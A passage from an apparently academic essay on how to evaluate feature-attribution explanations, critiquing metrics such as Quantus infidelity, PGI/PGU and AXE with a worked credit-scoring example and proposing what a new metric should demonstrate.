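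A language model can also answer from what it learned in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a document that correctly describes a programming command the model already knows. Removing the document doesn't change the answer, so it gets a low score, just as an irrelevant document would. The top-$k$ drop can't reveal this problem because it relies on removal too.

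They therefore grade explainers by correct answers, using a model that hasn't been trained on the relevant texts. One number is the share of the sources' benefit that remains when the model sees only the top $k$ passages. Another is the share lost when those passages are removed. The geometric mean of the two gives these values for the model Llama 3 8B:

| Explainer | Top passage | Top two | Top three |
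|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| AttriBoT | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| TracLLM | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

A different explainer scores best in each column. The differences may be mostly noise, because all the underlying shares for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM are multiples of one eighth, which is consistent with the sources having helped with only eight more questions.

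Trinh and colleagues then trained the model on some of the texts and compared the explainers' rankings before and after. The overlap was between 0.36 and 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. Two random orders of six passages, the number in their own dataset, would average roughly 0.3. They count the low overlap as a failure because a passage that supports the answer should keep its importance. That is the right standard for a reader who wants to verify the answer, but not for one who wants to know which text the model relied on, because that ranking should change once the model no longer needs the text.

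### What one number per feature leaves out

Quantus also warns that most metrics based on altered inputs ignore interactions between features. Part of this limit comes from the explanations themselves, so a better metric cannot remove it. Suppose one explainer detects that the short history and the high credit use matter only together, and another does not. If both can output only four numbers and both output explanation A, every metric must give them the same value.

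A metric can still show that an explanation's format leaves something out. When we reset every combination of the applicant's problems with equal weight, no list of four numbers had an infidelity below 1.28. Adding a fifth number for the pair of joint problems lowers the infidelity to 0. This longer list gives 4, 4, 3 and 2.5 for the single features and subtracts 4 whenever both joint problems are reset. The lowest infidelity that any list can reach therefore measures the error caused by the format itself, which a single explainer's infidelity does not.

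The same limit applies to language models. The linear datamodeling score, which ContextCite uses alongside the top-$k$ drop, measures whether sets of sources with higher total importance have a larger effect when removed. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) states the underlying assumption that the scores in a set can be added up. If two documents contain the same fact, removing either one changes little but removing both changes a lot, so the sum of their individual effects underestimates their joint effect.

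An explanation that included a number for every pair of features would quickly become unreadable. Four features have 6 pairs, 20 have 190, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 499,500. The explanation would still miss effects that need three features.

### What to report

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful only for a given model, family of alterations and tolerance, and requires that the model was trained to handle such alterations. The training requirement is too strict for our applicant, whose next record may be rare. But naming the model, the alterations and the tolerance takes little effort.

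Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an explanation, such as what it means for a feature to be absent. Quantus adds settings of the metric that often change the result: how it alters inputs, whether it rescales the importances and whether it keeps their signs. The software matters too, since the original authors haven't verified Quantus' versions of their metrics. For A's method in the credit example, a report could read:

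| What to state | Credit example |
|---|---|
| Question | How much does each single repair lower the score? |
| Model and output | the lender's formula, log-odds of default |
| Features | four yes-or-no fields |
| Explainer | exact Shapley values, clean record as baseline |
| Metric and settings | infidelity, one problem reset at a time to the clean record, signs kept, no rescaling |
| Cases | 100 customers, 49 with both joint problems |
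| Result and spread | average 0.98; 2 for those 49 customers, 0 for the rest |
| Values for comparison, for our applicant | A 2; B 0; A's numbers in random order 1.59 on average |
| Not tested | several repairs at once, other models, differences between groups |

Quantus recommends the random order as a control for checking that a metric behaves sensibly. Here the random order scores better than A, because shuffling sometimes moves a larger number to one of the two features that A understates. The metric is still working correctly, since A isn't meant to predict single repairs and B gets a perfect 0.

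## Making the case for a new metric

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, complain that researchers introduced many metrics as by-products of new explainers, to demonstrate the explainers' advantages. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues published the deletion and insertion curves with their explainer RISE, and Zhang and colleagues published the pointing game with their explainer, excitation backpropagation.

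A metric introduced alongside a new explainer can still be good. But it only has to separate that explainer from its rivals, so nobody has to find out which bad explanations would also do well. Wang and Wang looked for such explanations by deleting pixels from a standard image classifier's inputs, both in random order and in the order given by Grad-CAM. At first the random order lowered the classifier's score faster, which makes it the better explanation under pixel flipping.

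They then built a hybrid that deleted pixels in random order from the 15,000 to 30,000 that Grad-CAM ranked highest, out of about 50,000. The hybrid beat both Grad-CAM and the fully random order. Shuffling Grad-CAM's ranking can't add information about the classifier, so part of the result must come from the scattered holes, which make the image a more unusual input for the classifier than one solid patch does. Song and colleagues found the opposite bias, in favor of compact masks, after retraining.

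Their experiment on the pointing game used a linear classifier of handwritten digits. They gave the top-left pixel a large weight for every digit, which raised all ten scores equally and left the accuracy at 79.51%. The pixel now contributed more than any other to every score, so a correct list of contributions had to rank it first. The share of images whose top-ranked pixel fell inside the box around the digit dropped from 100% to 0. That zero is a fact about the model, and the explanation was right. (If the explanation were meant to say why one digit beat the others, though, it should have ignored a pixel that helps all ten equally.)

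Finding these faults required experiments on the metrics, with models and explanations built to expose them. Someone who has just invented an explainer has little reason to do that work, so metric design needs to be a research question of its own. Wang and Wang also advise researchers not to claim that an explanation is faithful until the problem of ground truth is solved. This goes too far, because we can check a specific claim without solving the general problem. For instance, we can confirm that explanation B gives the exact drop for each single repair.

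### Three principles for a metric

AXE, short for ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation, is a good case to study because Rawal and colleagues had no explainer of their own to promote. They also set out three principles that a metric should satisfy:

- **Local contextualization.** When the input changes, the metric should not always prefer the same explanation.
- **Model relativism.** When the model changes, the metric should not always prefer the same explanation.
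- **On-manifold evaluation.** If the model's outputs change only on unrealistic inputs, the metric values of explanations for realistic inputs should stay the same.

The first principle excludes metrics that compare every explanation with one fixed list of coefficients. The second excludes metrics that compare explanations with an outline of an object drawn by a person, because the outline stays the same whatever the model does. PGI and PGU violate the third because they add noise to the input. None of the eight earlier metrics that Rawal and colleagues consider satisfies all three principles.

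The principles are necessary conditions at best. The constant metric that Hedström and colleagues built as a check satisfies them all, since it never scores one explanation above another. Rawal and colleagues do say separately that a metric is unhelpful if it always gives different explanations the same score.

The third principle is also disputable, because an evaluator who follows it must ignore the unusual record our applicant would have after paying off her cards.

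### How AXE works

AXE measures how well the features named in an explanation predict the model's decisions. It needs a table of real cases and the model's decision, 0 or 1, for each of them. The procedure for one explanation is:

1. Take the $n$ features with the largest importances, ignoring their signs.
2. Drop all the other columns from the table.
3. Find the $k$ cases closest to the explained input on the remaining columns.
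4. Let these neighbours vote, each with the decision that the model gave it.
5. Check whether the vote matches the model's decision for the explained input.

An explainer's AXE value is the share of inputs for which the vote is right. To avoid choosing a single $n$, an evaluator can repeat the procedure for every $n$ and take the area under the resulting curve.

Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with 20,000 artificial points in four equal clusters, centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The model outputs 1 when $X_1 > 0$ and ignores $X_2$. Suppose $n = 1$ and the point being explained is (2, 2). If an explanation ranks $X_1$ first, the neighbours come from the two clusters on the right, where the output is always 1, and AXE is close to 1. If it ranks $X_2$ first, they come from the two upper clusters, where half the outputs are 1, and AXE is about 0.5. The better explanation,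 which ranks $X_1$ first, scored higher for every $k$ between 1 and 10,000. PGI, as described earlier, distinguishes the two explanations only when the noise is wide.

AXE has practical advantages too. It never runs the model on an altered input, so a model's owner can't improve the score by preparing the model for such inputs, as Hsia and colleagues did with comprehensiveness and sufficiency. An auditor who already has the explanations needs only a log of past cases and decisions to compute it.

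We can also apply AXE to the credit example, using the same customers and a cut-off of 5. Because the features are yes-or-no, many customers are equally close to the applicant, so everyone who matches her on the chosen features votes. The table shows the share of these customers that the lender refused. The last column repeats the calculation for a lender with the same formula but a delinquency rate of 80%.

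| Features kept | Refused, 20% with a delinquency | Refused, 80% with a delinquency |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency (A's top feature) | 59% | 59% |
| Short history (B's top feature) | 35% | 83% |
| Delinquency and inquiries (A's top two) | 100% | 100% |
| Short history and high credit use (B's top two) | 36% | 84% |

In the first population, only the votes based on A recover the applicant's refusal. In the second, both sets of votes recover it, and B's top feature predicts it better than A's does. Only the other customers differ between the two columns; the formula, the applicant and the explanations are the same.

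### What the numbers can hide

Rawal and colleagues also use AXE to score single explanations, including the four conflicting ones for the patient whom a neural network classed as diabetic. The gradient scored 0.4, LIME 0.6, Integrated Gradients 0.8 and SHAP 1.0, and they conclude that SHAP is the most useful for predicting the model's behaviour. These values look like the share of five neighbours that agreed with the model, in which case SHAP and Integrated Gradients differ by only one neighbour.

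They say that an uninformative explanation should have an AXE value near 0.5. That is true only when the model gives both decisions about equally often. In the first population, our lender accepts about 80% of its customers. If an explanation names an irrelevant feature and $k$ is large, the neighbours will nearly always vote to accept. The explainer then scores about 0.80 overall while failing every refused applicant, and refused applicants are the people who receive explanations.

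AXE also ignores the signs and sizes of the importances. An explanation in which our applicant's delinquency helped her would score as well as one that correctly showed it hurt her.

The choice of $k$ seems to matter less. On the OpenXAI benchmark, versions of AXE with 1, 3, 5 and 9 neighbours broadly agreed. An implementation also has to exclude the explained case from its own neighbours, which the printed algorithm doesn't mention. If it is included and $k = 1$, each case recovers its own decision regardless of the explanation.

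### Explanations that hide a protected feature

The main experiment tests whether a metric can detect a misleading explanation. Rawal and colleagues used models that base their decisions on a protected feature, such as race or gender, but whose decisions LIME or SHAP attributes to a harmless decoy. For each of ten settings, drawn from German Credit, COMPAS and a dataset on crime in American communities, they wrote explanations by hand that named the protected feature, a decoy or some other feature as the only important one. A metric passed if it rated the explanation naming the protected feature above those naming decoys.

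| | AXE | PGI | PGU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected feature rated above every decoy | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Protected feature rated above the decoys and the other features | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10, and one tie | 2 of 10 |

The second row shows a stricter test based on the published averages, and AXE's lead is larger on it. In one COMPAS setting, PGI passed the original test with 0.006 for the protected feature and 0 for the decoy, although the other features averaged 0.067.

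AXE scored the protected feature between 0.955 and 1.000 and the decoys between 0.68 and 0.77. This is strong evidence that AXE can expose a false explanation when one feature settles the decision. That is also the easiest case for AXE, because people who share the decisive feature nearly always get the same decision. A model that gave race a small weight among twenty other features would be harder to detect. The explanations were also written by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how well AXE ranks the output of real explainers, which usually spread importance over many features.

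A second experiment used real explainers, plus a random one as a check, on four OpenXAI datasets with a linear model and a neural network for each. Rawal and colleagues report that PGI and PGU ranked the random explanations particularly well, and that none of the earlier metrics reliably distinguished them from the others. This counts against PGI and PGU for the same reason as in the study by Chan and colleagues, though here too some of the real explainers may be little better than chance.

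### A copied feature

In the four-cluster example, every combination of high and low values occurs, so $X_2$ provides no information about $X_1$. Suppose instead that $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$. The model still outputs 1 when $X_1 > 0$ and does not use $X_2$. One explanation ranks $X_1$ first and another ranks $X_2$ first.

The distance between any two cases is now the same on either feature, so both explanations lead to the same neighbours, the same vote and the same AXE value for any data and any $k$. Changing the features separately distinguishes the explanations. At the point (2, 2), setting $X_1$ to −2 changes the output from 1 to 0, while setting $X_2$ to −2 does not change it.

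On-manifold evaluation rules out the point (−2, 2) because it can't occur in the data. A second model that uses only $X_2$ would agree with the first on every real case, so a metric that satisfies the principle must give each explanation the same value under both models. No such metric can identify which of the two features a model uses, so a better version of AXE couldn't fix the problem.

The reason becomes clearer if we write down what the vote estimates. Let $S$ be the set of named features and $m(x)$ the model's decision. The share of neighbours that agree with the model is an estimate of

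$$P\big(m(X) = m(x) \mid X_S = x_S\big).$$

An evaluator gets the same result by keeping the named features and filling in the rest from real cases that match on them. AXE is therefore close to an existing metric, sufficiency with conditional replacement, except that it estimates the missing values from nearest neighbours. It shares the drawback of conditional replacement described earlier, which is that a collection agency's letter counts as important even though the credit formula does not use it.

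Instead of a tie, AXE can give the better value to an explanation that names an entry the formula doesn't read. Suppose each customer's file also records whether another lender, using the same formula, refused the customer. This entry predicts our lender's every decision perfectly, although the formula doesn't read it. With $n = 1$, an explanation that names only this entry gets the best possible AXE value, and one that names the delinquency gets a worse one.

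Rawal and colleagues describe AXE as "an independent measure of explanation quality". It doesn't depend on altered inputs or reference explanations, but it measures quality only if one accepts their view that a good explanation names the features that best predict the model's output. They base this view on user studies in which explanations were useful when they helped people predict a model's output. AXE is therefore reliable for someone who has to anticipate a lender's decisions about ordinary customers, but not for an auditor who wants to know which fields the lender's formula reads.

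*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) is a workshop paper that returns to AXE. It is mostly by the same researchers and reprints the results of the hidden-feature experiment, so it isn't an independent test. It adds a stronger version of model relativism, which holds that if two models make similar predictions by different mechanisms, a metric should favour different explanations for them.

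The copied feature shows that the stronger principle can't always be combined with on-manifold evaluation. One of our two models uses $X_1$ and the other uses $X_2$, so the stronger principle requires different explanations, while on-manifold evaluation requires the same metric values. AXE follows on-manifold evaluation, so the paper's claim that it can determine when a model uses protected attributes is too broad. If customers' postcodes matched their ethnic groups exactly, AXE would give the same rating to an explanation naming postcode and one naming ethnic group, whichever the model used.

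### Whether new metrics are the remedy

Haufe and colleagues think the trouble starts earlier, with what they call algorithm-first development. Researchers design an explainer and then look for datasets on which it seems useful, so the abilities they report may be coincidental. LIME's inventors, for example, never defined which features would be the correct ones to highlight, so the algorithm became its own definition of importance. Haufe and colleagues propose a different order of work:

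1. Find out what the users need to know.
2. Turn that need into a formal problem.
3. Design an explainer that solves it.
4. Analyse the explainer mathematically.
5. Test it on data with known answers.
6. Only then improve secondary qualities such as stability.

Their example of the second step is work by Karimi and colleagues on recourse. The problem is to find the smallest intervention that changes a model's output, given a causal model of how a change in one feature affects the others. Stating it this way showed that a general solution requires complete knowledge of the causal model, which observational data alone can't provide. No metric would have revealed this limit, which led Karimi and colleagues to develop algorithms for partial knowledge.

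In the credit example, we can ignore such causal effects and ask for the smallest set of repairs that gets the applicant accepted. She needs two, and five of the six possible pairs would work. To choose among these five, the lender still needs to know how hard each repair would be for her.

A formal definition can be precise and still miss what people need. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can formally prove a definition right, and recommend choosing one by consensus among people from several professions. AXE partly meets their standard because it starts from a need and translates it into a test. It also avoids a fault they find in removal metrics. In their two-feature example, the best model's output is statistically independent of the suppressor variable, so an explanation that ranks the suppressor first scores no better than chance under AXE with $n = 1$.

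Shanklin and colleagues expect several metrics to survive, each justified for a particular use. They base the justification on what the explanation is about, what the rules require it to disclose, and what purposes that disclosure serves. On this view, AXE is one more way to make the requirement of faithfulness specific. Under AXE, an explanation is a claim that the named features are enough to predict the decision among cases like those on file. That interpretation doesn't suit a credit denial notice, because the notice must state factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender didn't score the other lender's refusal.

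The risk is that a researcher can think of a use for almost any metric after inventing it. Even an honest attempt to justify a metric may leave most questions open. In their study of denial notices, Shanklin and colleagues examined only the choice of comparisons, left the metric's other two components for later work, and still couldn't settle how to treat joint effects.

These two positions both begin with the user's question, but they disagree about suppressor variables. Haufe and colleagues want to exclude these variables for every purpose they discuss, whereas a denial notice may have to name them.

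A more radical response is to stop relying on such explanations. In 2019, Rudin urged researchers to stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable ones instead. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, by Afroogh and colleagues, including Haufe (2026), calls in its subtitle for "an overdue paradigm shift". Shanklin and colleagues cite it among works that find the theory of algorithmic explanation underdeveloped.

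Haufe and colleagues doubt that readable models would be enough, because linear models, too, give weight to suppressor variables. The lender's formula is also readable, but it doesn't determine which two reasons to print.

I don't think giving up explanations would help our applicant. The law still entitles her to reasons, so somebody will choose an explainer for her notice, and without a metric the lender has no stated standard for defending that choice. Wang and Wang make the milder proposal that researchers should show what an explanation is useful for, such as finding a fault in a model, instead of competing to prove it superior.

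None of these positions supports adding another general-purpose metric, but the first two leave room for one designed to answer a stated question.

### What a proposal should demonstrate

Sarpong and Commey wrote their reporting checklist for studies that use explanations, and two of its ten items concern evaluation metrics. In the same survey they list, for each common metric, what it measures, what it requires and how it mainly fails. A researcher who proposes a new metric could be asked for the same information, with evidence. The proposal should:

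1. **State the question and who asks it.** For AXE, this is whether someone who knows the named features could predict the model's decisions on ordinary cases.
2. **Show what is new.** This takes a pair of explanations that an existing metric ranks the other way or can't separate, and a reason to prefer the new ranking. The four-cluster example does this against PGI. It doesn't do so against sufficiency with conditional replacement, which would rank the two explanations as AXE does.
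3. **Give the values that bad explanations get.** These should include random lists and irrelevant features, on data where one decision is much more common than the other.
4. **Include a case that the metric ought to find hard.** A copied feature is a hard case for any metric that uses only real inputs, and a pair of features that matter only together is hard for any metric that removes one at a time.
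5. **Separate error from choice.** More neighbours or more samples may change a value because the estimate improves. A different replacement for missing features changes the question. Sarpong and Commey recommend a similar check when two explainers disagree, which is to compare each with a more expensive calculation before treating the disagreement as real.
6. **Report disagreements with other metrics.** Sarpong and Commey advise against treating any single metric as authoritative.
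7. **Pass a test that somebody else designed.** Researchers who choose the models, the explanations and the pass mark themselves can miss a weakness without meaning to.
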